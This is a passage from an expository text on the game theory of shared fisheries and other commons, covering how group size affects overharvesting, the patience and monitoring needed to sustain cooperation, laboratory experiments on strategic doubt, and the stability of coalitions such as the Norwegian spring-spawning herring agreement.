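Continuous-time models, in which users fish and the stock grows at every moment, can have many equilibria. The fish war is an exception, since its continuous-time version has no stock-dependent equilibrium, according to Amir and Nannerup. Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, studied n identical users with a limit on how fast each can fish. If the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule, and all of them lead to overuse in the long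 run. A sole owner lets the stock settle at the level where one more unit of fish would raise its growth by the owner's discount rate. In Sorger's equilibria, n users always end up with a smaller stock than a sole owner whose discount rate is n times theirs.

If a stock grows at the rate x(1 − x) and users discount the future at 5 per cent a year, a sole owner would keep the stock at 0.475. With two users it must end up below 0.45, with five below 0.375 and with ten below 0.25. The stock may settle far below these limits, and it may take a very long time to do so. Sorger proved that, if the initial stock is large enough, some equilibria stay arbitrarily close to the sole owner's level for arbitrarily long. Someone who surveyed such a fishery for fifty years could therefore reasonably think its users were managing it well.

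Sorger also asked when it is an equilibrium for everyone to fish as fast as they can until the stock is gone. This becomes possible if there are enough users, if they are impatient enough, or if each can fish fast enough. Suppose the stock is the same, users value the square root of their catch, and each boat can remove fish at twice the stock's fastest rate of growth. By Sorger's conditions, the race to extinction is then an equilibrium for three or more users but not for two. For groups of three to ten, the equilibria that keep some fish also exist, so whether the fishery survives depends on what the users expect of one another and not on N alone.

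Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, take this further. They prove that almost any path of the stock, including growth, decline and chaotic swings, can be an equilibrium for any number of users from two upwards. To do this, they choose the users' tastes to fit the path. The users care about the size of the stock as well as their catch, and may need to discount the future heavily. In one of the constructions, the weight a user puts on their own catch is 1/n, which falls as the group grows. The theorem therefore shows that shared access alone need not make the stock decline, but it doesn't show what happens when more people with the same tastes join a given group.

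### Very many users

In the fish war, the share left in the water falls roughly in proportion to 1/N once N is large, and both the stock and the total catch go to zero. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) contains a similar result for fleets that choose where to fish. In uniform waters, there are equilibria in which the total catch goes to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. In the one-season pool, by contrast, the rent goes to zero as the number of users grows, but the total harvest stays large.

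For decades, economists found the open-access path with a short cut. They assumed that newcomers wipe out the rent in every season, as in Gordon's fishery, and worked out the stock from one season to the next. The more careful method is to solve the game for N users who look ahead and then let N grow without limit. In 1987 Salant and Negri published an example in which the two methods disagreed, contrary to what most people had assumed. The short cut predicted that the resource would die out, while the game predicted that it would grow for ever. In *When Is the Standard Analysis of Common Property Extraction under Free Access Correct?*, Brooks, Murray and colleagues (1999) gave fairly weak conditions under which the short cut is right. The two methods agree in the fish war, where fishing costs nothing. Rent remains as long as any fish do, so open access empties the sea, as would an unlimited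 number of forward-looking users.

Another way to handle a large N is to assume a population so big that no single person affects the stock. Dayanıklı and Laurière (2025), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games*, take this approach and prove that its solutions are close to equilibrium for large finite groups. When all users are purely selfish, their model produces the tragedy of the commons. They regard this as a weakness because field studies often find no such tragedy, so they let either each person be partly cooperative or part of the population cooperate fully. The long-run fish stock then depends on the assumed level of cooperation, which this kind of model cannot explain.

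### Which effects of N depend on the model

The weaker reason to save seems to be the most general of these effects. It appears in the fish war as a tax that rises with N, in Sorger's model as a ceiling on the stock that falls with n, and in the example with the 0.6 threshold as a reward for restraint that more people have to share. It does not require a single well-mixed stock. *Centralized and Competitive Extraction for Distributed Renewable Resources with Nonlinear Reproduction* (2025) spreads the resource over several connected sites and again finds that competing users who respond to the stock extract more than a planner would. The effect disappears for every N if users follow fixed plans instead of responding to the stock.

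Extinction is a much less general result. In the fish war, a finite number of users never drives the stock to zero, because the growth law R^α makes tiny stocks recover extremely fast. When the stock grows at a fixed rate, adding the sixth user in the earlier example is enough to drive it to extinction. In real fisheries, harvesting costs can prevent this. If the last fish are expensive to find, fishers stop looking for them, and even an open-access fishery can keep some of its stock.

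*The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk* (Walker, Weikard and Richter) adds to the fish war a chance that the stock disappears for good, which rises as users leave fewer fish. Users then no longer take a constant share of the stock. If the stock grows slowly or they are impatient, they may fish it out at once, since the fish might not be there next year. In the paper's two-user example, users fish out the stock at once under a wider range of conditions when they compete than when they act together, because competition leaves fewer fish and so makes a collapse more likely.

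Joint management can be worse for the fish than competition. Akao and Sorger cite a model by Dockner and Nishimura in which cooperating users would run the stock down to zero while competing users would keep some of it. Da Costa reports that, in work by Doyen and colleagues on several species, a very large number of competing users wipes out every species they value, but a small number can leave more species alive than joint management would. One possible reason is that competition thins out a top predator, which lets the smaller predators it eats multiply.

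## Can the threat of retaliation hold a large group to its agreement?

Ines and Tor fish the same bay every season, and each remembers what the other did last year. They could agree to fish three days each, and that if either ever fishes a fourth day, both will go back to four days for good. This is a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then harvests without restraint, either permanently or for a set time. Game theorists call the permanent version grim trigger.

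If Ines cheats, she gains 2 crates that season (20 instead of 18) and loses 2 crates every season afterwards (16 instead of 18). If a crate next season is worth δ crates to her today, her losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 whenever δ is at least one half. The threat is believable because four days each is an equilibrium, so neither of them would want to go back on it alone.

The same reasoning works for any commons. Let C be what a user earns each season under the agreement, D what the user earns in the season of cheating, and P what the user earns each season once the agreement has collapsed. Nobody gains by cheating if

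δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The chance that a user will leave the fishery lowers δ, as impatience does. If that chance is one in ten each year, the user's δ is at most 0.9, however patient they are. Slow detection has a similar effect. If the others notice cheating only after three seasons, δ³ rather than δ has to clear the threshold, so a δ of 0.95 counts as 0.86.

The folk theorem guarantees that sufficiently patient users can sustain the best outcome. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* explains that they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each user more than the others could limit that user to. The theorem holds for a hundred users as well as for two, so a large group can always cooperate in principle. But its members may need to be far more patient than those of a small group, and they may find it harder to trust one another to try.

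### The patience that N users need

In the pool from the one-season game, M = (a − w)²/4b is the largest rent. Users who share it equally get C = M/N each. If the agreement collapses into the one-season equilibrium, each gets P = 4M/(N + 1)². A cheat faces N − 1 others who are still holding back, and does best by taking half of the room they leave. This earns D = M(N + 1)²/4N². Putting the three into the condition gives

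δ ≥ (N + 1)²/((N + 1)² + 4N).

In the running example, each of the eight users puts in 4.5 tokens and earns a rent of 40.5. A user who cheats would put in 20.25 tokens and earn 102.5, a gain of 62. In every season after that, each user earns 16, which is 24.5 less than under the agreement. Cheating is profitable unless δ is at least 0.72.

| Users | Cheat's harvest as a multiple of the agreed share | Smallest δ that holds the optimum | Highest discount rate per season |
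|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 89% |
| 8 | 4.5 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 20 | 10.5 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0.96 | 4% |

The last column is the group's efficiency without an agreement, 4N/(N + 1)², which is the share of the rent users would keep if the agreement collapsed. The formula for δ simplifies to one divided by one plus that efficiency, so users can hold the optimum if their discount rate per season is no higher than the efficiency. A group that would lose nearly all the rent in a collapse therefore needs the most patience. This is because, with a hundred users, each loses at most a hundredth of the rent per season in a collapse but can take more than a quarter of it in one season by cheating.

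The same algebra applies to cartels, since the price falls as firms sell more, just as the return falls as users harvest more. A graph in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter of course notes on cartels, shows the smallest discount factor that sustains an agreement rising towards 1 as firms are added. It rises slowly enough that fairly big groups can still cooperate, up to 77 users at a discount rate of 5 per cent a season.

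Users who are not patient enough to sustain the optimum can still agree on a smaller cut in harvesting. The course notes work this out for cartels, whose members look for the lowest output at which nobody wants to cheat. In the running example, a hundred users with δ = 0.9 cannot hold the total to the optimal 36 tokens, but they can hold it to about 53. That keeps 78 per cent of the rent, against 4 per cent with no agreement. Eight users with δ = 0.5 can hold the total to 48 tokens and keep 89 per cent. So in this model, a group that becomes too large to sustain the optimum loses only part of the rent.

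The formula also assumes that a cheat can expand without limit, but few members of a group of a hundred could suddenly harvest fifty times their share. Suppose the hundred users together own only enough boats to put in 64 tokens, or 0.64 each. A cheat then gains 2.5 in the season of cheating and loses 2.0 in each later season, and the smallest discount factor that sustains the agreement drops from 0.96 to 0.56. In the version of the eight-player game with 10 tokens each, it drops from 0.72 to 0.59. *Cooperative equilibria in fisheries* (2007) makes this point about fishing agreements between states, where the gain from breaking the agreement depends on how much excess capacity the fleets have. A cap on fleet size can therefore support an agreement on the catch even if the cap is too loose to limit the catch itself.

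### Harsher punishments

Returning to the one-season equilibrium is a fairly mild punishment for a small group, because two users still keep 89 per cent of the rent. The course notes describe a harsher scheme, called carrot and stick. After anyone cheats, all users harvest so much that they all lose money for a season, and then they return to the agreement. If anyone skips the punishment, it is repeated. Users accept the season of losses because the agreement resumes afterward.

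In the running example, eight users could punish cheating by putting in about 12 tokens each for one season. Each would lose about 62, which is what the cheat had gained. This threat lowers the smallest discount factor that sustains the agreement from 0.72 to 0.60. With a hundred users, it falls only from 0.962 to 0.961, because their ordinary equilibrium already leaves almost no rent for a harsher punishment to take away.

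### When a cheat can strip the stock

A cheat can take at most one season's rent from a pool that refills every season, but in a fishery the cheat can also take the stock that the others have been saving. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, studied how this affects the number of users who can keep an agreement. He was interested in countries that share a fish stock, and wrote shortly after a United Nations conference had agreed on rules for stocks that cross the 200-mile limit.

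In his model, N identical countries fish a stock that lives everywhere at once, and the fish cost more to catch as they get scarcer. Under the agreement, the countries leave the jointly best stock in the water. A cheat takes its normal share and then keeps fishing until the next fish would cost as much as it sells for. From the next season on, everyone fishes down to that break-even level every year. Let G be the group's profit per season under the agreement, L its profit per season after the collapse, and B the one-off profit from stripping the stock. The agreement holds if

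N < (δ/(1 − δ)) · (G − L)/B.

The cheat keeps all of B but bears only 1/N of the loss G − L, and so N appears alone on the left.

One of Hannesson's cases has low fishing costs (0.1 on a scale where 1 would make even an untouched stock not worth fishing) and a stock that grows by at most 20 per cent a season. With δ = 0.9, the best plan leaves about 35 per cent of the unfished stock in the water. With profit measured in units of the unfished stock's sale value, the group earns 0.033 a season. A cheat who strips the stock earns an extra 0.123, almost four seasons of the whole group's profit. After the collapse the group earns only 0.0014 a season. The bound on the number of countries is 2.3, so the agreement can hold between two countries but not three.

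With δ = 0.95 the limit is 3 users, and with δ = 0.99 it is 15. The formula for the refilling pool gives limits of 33, 73 and 393 users at the same three discount factors. The limits differ mostly because the saved-up stock grows slowly and a single cheat can empty it in one season.

The limit roughly doubles if the stock can grow by up to 50 per cent a season instead of 20 per cent, because a collapse then means losing more growth. It also roughly doubles if the cost rises from 0.1 to 0.9, because high costs reduce how much a cheater would take. Other researchers had argued that cooperation is easier on an unproductive commons. Hannesson's results support this for high costs but not for slow growth.

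Punishment can work without lasting forever, but it has to last a long time if the stock grows slowly. For the two countries with δ = 0.9, Hannesson's formula gives a minimum of 19 seasons, not counting the years the fish would need to recover. Two governments seem unlikely to keep up the punishment for that long when both would gain by stopping.

Hannesson found that a small difference in costs is enough to bring the limit down to little more than two countries, whatever the discount rate, the cost level or the growth of the stock. If the agreement collapses, a country that fishes more cheaply than the rest can thin the stock until the others earn little, and it suffers less from the collapse than they do. In the case above, if the others' costs are more than 18 per cent higher, it can keep the stock so thin that they cannot fish at a profit. The limit falls most steeply where it had been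 high, because each member of a large group already had little to lose from a collapse.

The limit rises a great deal if the fish stay put during the season. Hannesson modeled countries that each fish their own waters, with the stock mixing only between seasons, so a cheat can strip only its own patch. Where at most two countries could cooperate before, any number now can. But lowering δ to 0.85 reduces the limit to 7, and halving the fishing cost instead reduces it to 11. If the others notice the cheating at once and respond in the same season, cheating is never profitable.

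Retaliation also requires a known set of users. In Hannesson's last case, one country controls most of a fish stock, and the rest lies on the high seas, where anyone can fish it down to break-even. The country has nobody to threaten there. When it controls 95 per cent of the stock, it leaves only three-quarters as many fish as would be best, and the whole fishery is worth a third less.

### When nobody can tell who cheated

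Hannesson's countries can punish without knowing who cheated, because the punishment hurts everyone alike. Many real groups can see the state of the pasture or the water table but not each other's harvests. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, studied how well such groups can cooperate. In their fishery, if the stock falls below the agreed level, all users fish so hard for one season that they lose money, then let the stock recover and cooperate again. The punishment harvest in this carrot-and-stick scheme is just large enough for the loss to cancel the value of a cheat's later profits, and no credible threat can be harsher.

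In their numerical example, cooperation is easier to sustain with four users than with three, and at δ = 0.9 only the group of four can sustain it. For users to be willing to carry out the punishment, someone who skips it must not be able to profit by fishing while the others take their losses. The more users there are, the less each has to overfish to remove that profit. Similarly, in the pool from the running example, removing it takes 36 tokens each with three users but only 10.3 each with eight.

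Above four users, the growing temptation to cheat outweighs this advantage, and each further user makes cooperation harder. Tarui and colleagues note that Mason and Phillips (1997) found the most cooperation in laboratory groups of three, out of sizes from two to five. This is only a loose match, since the peak is at three rather than four. Tarui and colleagues also argue that people are more likely to carry out a short, harsh punishment than an endless one, which the group would always be tempted to call off.

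Their users see the stock perfectly, and only cheating can lower it. If the stock also varies naturally, a poor breeding year can look like cheating, and *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* warns that a grim trigger would then end cooperation permanently even though nobody had cheated. Mistakes by users also become a bigger problem as the group grows. If each user has a 1 per cent chance per season of overharvesting by accident, a group of eight will have an accident in about 8 per cent of seasons, and a group of a hundred in 63 per cent.

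A large group thus needs good information about individuals. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) studied games in which chance blurs each player's actions separately. They proved that cooperation is impossible if the amount of information the players' signals can reveal per player is much smaller than the discount rate. A group can therefore grow without losing cooperation only if its monitoring grows too. If a hundred fishers join and the number of inspectors stays the same, there is less information about each fisher.

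Sugaya and Wolitzky also studied large groups in which a few members might defect whatever happens. A large group almost certainly contains some members like this. If the only punishment falls on everybody, the rational members may as well defect too, because they will be punished anyway. Cooperation can survive if the group can make the defectors worse off than the average member. This is a reason to doubt that the trigger strategies above, which punish the whole group, could govern hundreds of people.

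### Doubt about what the others will do

Larger groups do not always need more patience to keep an agreement. Martinez-Martinez and Normann, whose experiment appears below, cite standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less (Fonseca and Normann 2008; Kühn 2012). Even in the refilling pool, if each user may choose only between the optimal share and the one-season equilibrium harvest, the smallest discount factor that sustains the agreement is one half for any number of users. The figures in the first table are higher because they allow a cheat to harvest more than the equilibrium amount.

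A large group would still find it harder to cooperate in this two-choice pool because of strategic uncertainty. Everyone harvesting selfishly every season is also always an equilibrium, so a user who holds back is betting that the others will too.

Ines may think that Tor is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to fish four days every season. If she starts with three days, she expects 16.5 crates in the first season, the average of 18 and 15. If she starts with four, she expects 18, the average of 20 and 16. Starting with three days lowers her expected catch that season by 1.5 crates, but gives her an even chance of catching 2 more crates in every later season. It is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.6, although cooperation is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5.

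For N users, the comparison is easier with payoffs on a common scale, where full cooperation earns 1 and full defection earns 0. Let g be the extra amount someone gains by defecting alone, so that a lone defector earns 1 + g, and let l be what someone loses by cooperating alone. Payoffs in between depend on the fraction of the others who cooperate. If each of the others independently follows the grim trigger with probability p, then holding back costs pg + (1 − p)l on average in the first season. It leads to lasting cooperation only if all N − 1 others hold back as well, which has a probability of p^(N − 1). Holding back is the better choice if

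(δ/(1 − δ)) · p^(N − 1) ≥ pg + (1 − p)l.

The cost on the right does not depend on N at all. The chance of success on the left shrinks with every added user. If p is one half, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (g + l)/(g + l + (1/2)^(N − 2)).

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it passes this test. If p is 1, so that every player is sure of the others, the condition becomes δ ≥ g/(1 + g). The threshold therefore depends on N only when players doubt one another, in which case it can rise steeply as N grows.

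In the two-choice version of the quadratic pool, g is always 1 and l is 1/N. A lone cooperator loses less in a larger group because each user's share of the harvest is smaller, but this helps cooperation very little.

| Users | Smallest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium | Smallest δ if each of the others is as likely to defect as to cooperate | Confidence needed in each of the others at δ = 0.95 |
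|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.986 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.999996 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.50 | practically 1 | 97% |

The last column is probably the more useful, since it doesn't require users to treat their neighbours' choices as random. When users care about the future, even a slight hope that the other will cooperate is reason enough to try in a group of two, but in a group of a hundred each user must be nearly certain that every other will cooperate.

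### Experiments that separate temptation from doubt

Most experiments on group size change both the temptation to defect and players' doubt about whether others will cooperate, so they cannot show which matters. Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, held the temptation constant. In the basic version of their game, a player who cooperated earned between 6 and 14 points, depending on the fraction of the others who cooperated, and a player who defected always earned 4 points more. Full cooperation gave everyone 14 and full defection gave everyone 10, in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. The smallest discount factor at which the threat of retaliation could sustain cooperation was therefore the same for every group size.

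Players in a Düsseldorf laboratory could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Each participant played 21 games in groups of varying size and composition, and could see how many of the others were cooperating but not who. Cooperation averaged 57 per cent in pairs and fell steadily with group size to 13 per cent in groups of nine. The break between three and four players was sharper than these averages suggest. Pairs and groups of three often reached full cooperation and got better at it with practice, while groups of four or more almost never reached it and lost most of their cooperation within the first minute.

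With temptation held constant, doubt is the natural explanation. The pattern fits the direction the theory predicts, but not its exact threshold. The program updated choices every tenth of a second, which made the discount factor about 0.998. By the formula, cooperation should then have been worthwhile for groups as large as nine facing even odds. One possible reason for the mismatch is that people take longer than a tenth of a second to react. Someone who takes two seconds to respond to a defection has an effective discount factor of about 0.967, just below the 0.970 that a group of six would need. The players may also have believed their odds were worse than even.

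In two further versions, Martinez-Martinez and Normann raised the lone defector's payoff to 22 or cut the lone cooperator's to 2. Both changes lowered cooperation, and group size then mattered less because even pairs had trouble cooperating. With the higher reward for defecting, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of group size from zero.

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) varied the number of players and the temptation to defect separately. Participants at the University of Pittsburgh played 20 repeated games, each with a three-in-four chance of continuing after every round. Each player earned $20 a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. A player gained $9 by defecting when the temptation was high and $1 when it was low. A single defector removed the benefits of cooperation for all the other players.

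The design tests whether a smaller temptation can offset the effect of a larger group. By their calculation, a player in a pair with the $9 temptation should cooperate if the other player is at least 33 per cent likely to do so. With four players and the same temptation, each of the others must be at least 69 per cent likely to cooperate. Cutting the temptation to $1 lowers this threshold to 33 per cent, and then increasing the group to ten raises it to 69 per cent again.

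| Players | Temptation | Confidence needed in each of the others | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

Larger groups cooperated much less at either level of temptation. The predicted trade-off between group size and temptation held for later cooperation, which was 45 per cent among pairs with the high temptation and 41 per cent among groups of four with the low one. It failed for first-round choices, where the groups of four were far more willing to try cooperating. It also failed for the larger groups, as groups of ten did better than groups of four with the high temptation, although in theory they should have done equally well. Players' willingness to try seems to depend mostly on how much they lose if the attempt fails, whereas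 lasting cooperation depends on whether everybody tries at once. If four players are each 79 per cent likely to cooperate, all four do so only 39 per cent of the time.

Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size without warning partway through some sessions. First-round cooperation jumped from 18 to 60 per cent as soon as groups of four became pairs. When pairs became groups of four, cooperation persisted for a while but fell to 17 per cent by the last game. A community that doubles in size might similarly keep cooperating for some time before cooperation declines.

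In another treatment, only two of the four players had to cooperate for all to benefit. These groups succeeded in 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 36 per cent for pairs in which both had to cooperate, even though two cooperators should be easier to find among four players than among two. Each player had a reason to hope that two of the others would cooperate instead. Groups of four that needed all four players never succeeded. Allowing some free riders thus helped, but while it reduced the doubt about whether enough players would cooperate, it added a new doubt about who would get to free ride.

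### What talking does

If doubt is the obstacle, letting people talk should remove much of it. Boczoń and colleagues tested this in their worst case, four players with the $9 temptation, by letting the players exchange free-form messages before each of the last ten games. Their introduction says that cooperation in the first round rose from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent, while their detailed results put the figure with chat at 99 per cent. Cooperation in later rounds was about 80 per cent.

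They then repeated the treatment with a one-in-two chance of continuing instead of three in four. At those odds and with the $9 temptation, cooperation is only just an equilibrium, so a player gains nothing by keeping the agreement, even if certain that the others will keep it. Chat still raised first-round cooperation to 30 per cent, but cooperation fell to 4 per cent in later rounds. Talking removed players' doubts about each other without reducing the temptation to break the agreement. A fishing community that meets every week may therefore hold to an agreement that strangers could not, but only if its members care enough about later seasons and can see when someone breaks it. The groups also had only four players, so the experiment does not show whether chat among a hundred people would help as much.

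### How closely these games resemble a commons

The payoffs in the Düsseldorf experiment are closer to those of a commons than the Pittsburgh game's are. They rise linearly with the fraction of others who hold back, as in the quadratic pool when users choose between two harvests. The main difference is that a lone cooperator's loss shrinks with group size in the pool but not in the experiment. For nine players, the smaller loss lowers the threshold with even odds only from 0.996 to 0.993. In the Pittsburgh game, one defector cancels the whole benefit of the others' cooperation. A pasture with one extra herd is still worth more than one that everyone overgrazes, so that game probably exaggerates how fragile a large commons is.

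Harvesters can also cooperate partially. In half of their sessions, Martinez-Martinez and Normann replaced the two buttons with a slider, so that players could build trust by cooperating a little and raising the amount if the others followed. Cooperation was much lower overall with the slider than with the buttons, and the difference was largest in the smallest groups. Only a handful of pairs reached full cooperation, because too few players were willing to move first. Larger groups still cooperated less than smaller ones, but the decline was smaller than with the buttons because the small groups cooperated so little to begin with.

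Both experiments were designed to keep the temptation to defect from growing with group size. In a commons where users have spare boats or pumps, however, a larger group has to overcome more temptation as well as more doubt.

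## What happens when only some users agree to hold back?

Suppose a third boat, Mara's, starts fishing alongside Ines and Tor, and the bay stays the same size. If all three fish selfishly, each goes out for three days and earns 9 crates. Ines and Tor then agree to fish as one owner with two boats would and to split the catch, but Mara doesn't join. Ines and Tor cut back to two days each, and Mara goes up to four. Ines and Tor now earn 8 crates each, one fewer than before the deal, while Mara earns 16.

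Ines and Tor have formed a coalition, a subset of users who agree to harvest as if they were one user. In the simplest coalition models, members keep their promises and nobody retaliates against outsiders, so the only question is who joins.

### How outsiders respond

If k of N users form a coalition, the pool has N − k + 1 independent decision-makers: the coalition and the N − k outsiders. The one-season formulas apply with that number in place of N. Each decision-maker earns 4M/(N − k + 2)², where M is the largest rent available, and the coalition has to divide its share among k members. Each member therefore earns

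4M/(k(N − k + 2)²),

and each outsider earns k times as much. With the eight users of the running example, M is 324 and the results are as follows.

| Members | Harvest per member | Harvest per outsider | Total harvest | Rent per member | Rent per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | 64 | – | 16 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 63 | 10.1 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 60 | 9.0 | 36 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 54 | 13.5 | 81 |
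| 7 | 3.4 | 24 | 48 | 20.6 | 144 |
| 8 | 4.5 | – | 36 | 40.5 | – |

When six of eight users agree to hold back, they harvest 30 fewer tokens in total than without an agreement, and the two outsiders together harvest 20 more. In this pool, one outsider replaces half of whatever the members give up, two replace two-thirds, and four replace four-fifths. Members gain from the agreement only if nearly everyone joins, which means at least seven users out of eight, 17 out of 20, or 92 out of 100.

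The loss occurs because the outsiders respond by harvesting more. Rettieva's *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems* distinguishes outsiders who know that a coalition has formed from those who do not and keep harvesting as before. If the two outsiders in the running example kept to 8 tokens each, the six members would earn 32.7 each instead of 13.5. But a coalition is hard to keep secret, and anyone who sees the returns improve has a reason to harvest more.

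### Six people who can talk and two who cannot

Schmitt, Swope and Walker (2000), in *Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, tested in the laboratory what happens when only some users agree to hold back. In earlier experiments with the investment game, when each player had 10 tokens, groups whose members could all talk face to face before every round obtained 99 per cent of the possible rent, compared with 34 per cent for groups that could not. With 25 tokens each, the figures were 73 and 21 per cent. Schmitt and colleagues let only six of the eight users talk, and the users could not see what any one person had harvested.

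In one version, the two outsiders were computerised players whose harvests the experimenters drew at random. In the other two, they were people in a separate room, with different limits in each version on how much they could put into the pool. The random outsiders could not respond to the group's restraint, so they made cheating hard to detect without adding a strategic opponent.

Schmitt and colleagues found that human outsiders took advantage when the group cut back. Members also broke their agreements more often when monitoring was poor and they could blame the outsiders for the overharvesting. The groups expected these problems, which made it hard for them to agree on a rule at all.

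Their hesitation was reasonable if the stakes were like those in the running example. If six people there each kept to 4.5 tokens, their share of the optimum, and the outsiders responded selfishly, the six would earn 16.9 each, against 16 with no agreement. Even the best harvest they could commit to, 6 tokens each, would earn them only 18. A member who suspected even a little cheating would therefore lose very little by abandoning the deal. But if neither outsider could put in more than 10 tokens, the six could earn about 28 each, and the group of eight would reach 92 per cent efficiency. A coalition may therefore gain more from limiting how much outsiders can put in than from better promises among its own members.

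### Why full agreements come apart

An agreement that benefits everyone can still fail, because a user may gain more by staying out. Under the usual test, which comes from economists' work on cartels, a coalition is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability), assuming nobody else joins or leaves.

When all eight users cooperate, each earns M/8, or 0.125M. A user who leaves faces a coalition of seven and earns 4M/9, or about 0.44M. In the running example, the user earns 144 by leaving instead of 40.5 by cooperating.

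For a coalition of k members with m outsiders, a member is content to stay if

k ≤ ((m + 3)/(m + 2))².

The right-hand side is at most 2.25, when there are no outsiders. With one outsider it is 1.78, which is too small for a coalition of two. So a coalition is stable only if the pool has just two users and both join. With three or more users, every coalition loses members until none is left.

Pedro Pintassilgo and Marko Lindroos published this result for fisheries in 2008, and *Cooperative and coalition games*, a set of lecture slides on their model, works through it step by step. The fish stock in their model breeds and carries over from year to year, but they compare only long-run steady states, in which the catch follows the same kind of parabola in fishing effort as the yield of the one-season pool. The payoffs are therefore the same as above, with M as the fishery's highest yearly profit.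 *International Fisheries Agreements* (Pintassilgo, Kronbak and Lindroos, 2014) reports that Kwon (2006) found the same limit in the fish war, where no coalition of more than two countries survives if all countries choose their catches at the same time.

Steady-state analysis leaves out the profit a country makes while it fishes down the stock that the others have saved. That profit was the main temptation in Hannesson's model, and counting it would make leaving the agreement even more attractive.

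### Paying countries to stay

These models matter for policy because countries share the stocks that provide about a third of the world's marine catch. Under a 1995 United Nations agreement, countries are to manage stocks that straddle coastal waters and the high seas through regional organisations, which are open to any state with a "real interest" in the fishery. A state can decline to join and keep fishing, and organisations have struggled to stop this.

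If all users are alike, side payments can keep everyone cooperating only when there are two users. Full cooperation produces the largest total to share, but in larger groups that total is too small to give each member as much as they could earn by leaving. With eight users, full cooperation yields 324, but each member could earn 144 by leaving, so keeping them all would take 1,152. With three users, it would take a third more than full cooperation yields.

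Countries with different fishing costs have more profit to share, because their coalition can let its cheapest fleet do all the fishing and pay the other members to stay in port. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, drew 50,000 random sets of fishing costs for each number of countries and kept only those in which every country would find it worthwhile to fish. They then checked whether the coalition's profit covered what its members could earn by leaving. If it does, the profit can be divided so that no member gains by leaving.

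| States | Profit lost with no agreement | Chance that side payments can hold a full agreement | Share of the lost profit that stable coalitions recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 26% | 78% | 87% |
| 4 | 34% | 35% | 55% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| 6 | 45% | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | 59% | 0% | 3% |

Unequal costs help a great deal in small groups, since three states with identical costs recover nothing through partial cooperation. With ten states, unequal costs barely help. Cheaper fishing makes the problem worse because it gives states outside the agreement more reason to expand their fishing. Hannesson found that cost differences made cooperation harder, but the countries in his analysis split the profit equally, which gives the low-cost country too little reason to stay in the agreement.

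### The herring fishery

Real fisheries differ from these models because fish move between waters where different fleets have the right to fish. Norwegian spring-spawning herring breed off western Norway and feed across the north-east Atlantic, passing through several countries' waters and an area of the high seas. The stock collapsed in the late 1960s. Its spawning stock fell from around 10 million tonnes to 2,000 tonnes by 1972, and recovery took more than two decades.

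Arnason, Magnusson and Agnarsson (2000), in *The Norwegian Spring Spawning Herring Fishery*, simulated the fishery with five players: Norway, Iceland, Russia, the Faroe Islands and the European Union. A player could fish only in its own waters, in those of its coalition partners and on the high seas. Without any agreement, the players nearly wiped out the herring, and their combined future earnings had a present value of about 4 billion Icelandic krónur. Full cooperation raised this to 12.6 billion and maintained a stock of about 4.4 million tonnes.

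Yet Norway, with by far the largest zone, earned 3.4 billion in the free-for-all and 2.7 billion under full cooperation if each country kept the profit from its own catch. It also earned less in every smaller coalition it could join than in the free-for-all. The study therefore concluded that no agreement could include Norway without side payments. It judged that the full agreement would be quite stable if the profit were divided by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each player the average of what it adds to every possible coalition.

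That judgement compares the agreement mainly with having no agreement. The study's payoffs show a problem if one player leaves and the other four carry on.

| | Shapley share | Earnings if it alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5,554 | 3,754 |
| Iceland | 1,856 | 360 |
| Russia | 1,958 | 332 |
| Faroe Islands | 2,339 | 613 |
| European Union | 897 | 1,963 |

*Millions of krónur, present value.*

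The European Union would more than double its earnings by leaving the agreement. But the amounts that the five parties could each earn by leaving add up to about 7,000 million krónur, and full cooperation is worth 12,600 million, so a different division of the profit could keep all five in. The European Union would need at least 1,963 million, which the others could easily afford. No division could keep five identical users of an open pool together, but one can work for the herring countries because most of them lose access to rich waters, and most of the profit, when they leave.

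Studies of other fisheries differ on whether an agreement can hold. Pintassilgo (2003) found that no division of the profits could sustain a full agreement on Atlantic bluefin tuna. For Baltic cod, Kronbak and Lindroos (2007) found that an agreement could hold if its members based their shares on what each could earn as a free rider, in cases where dividing profits by the Shapley value failed.

Governments rarely pay each other cash for fish. Arnason and colleagues suggest that offering access to one another's waters may be easier. By the time of their study, the five parties had agreed on an overall quota, which they divided roughly in line with their recent catches and planned to renegotiate from time to time.

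### When a collapse threatens everyone

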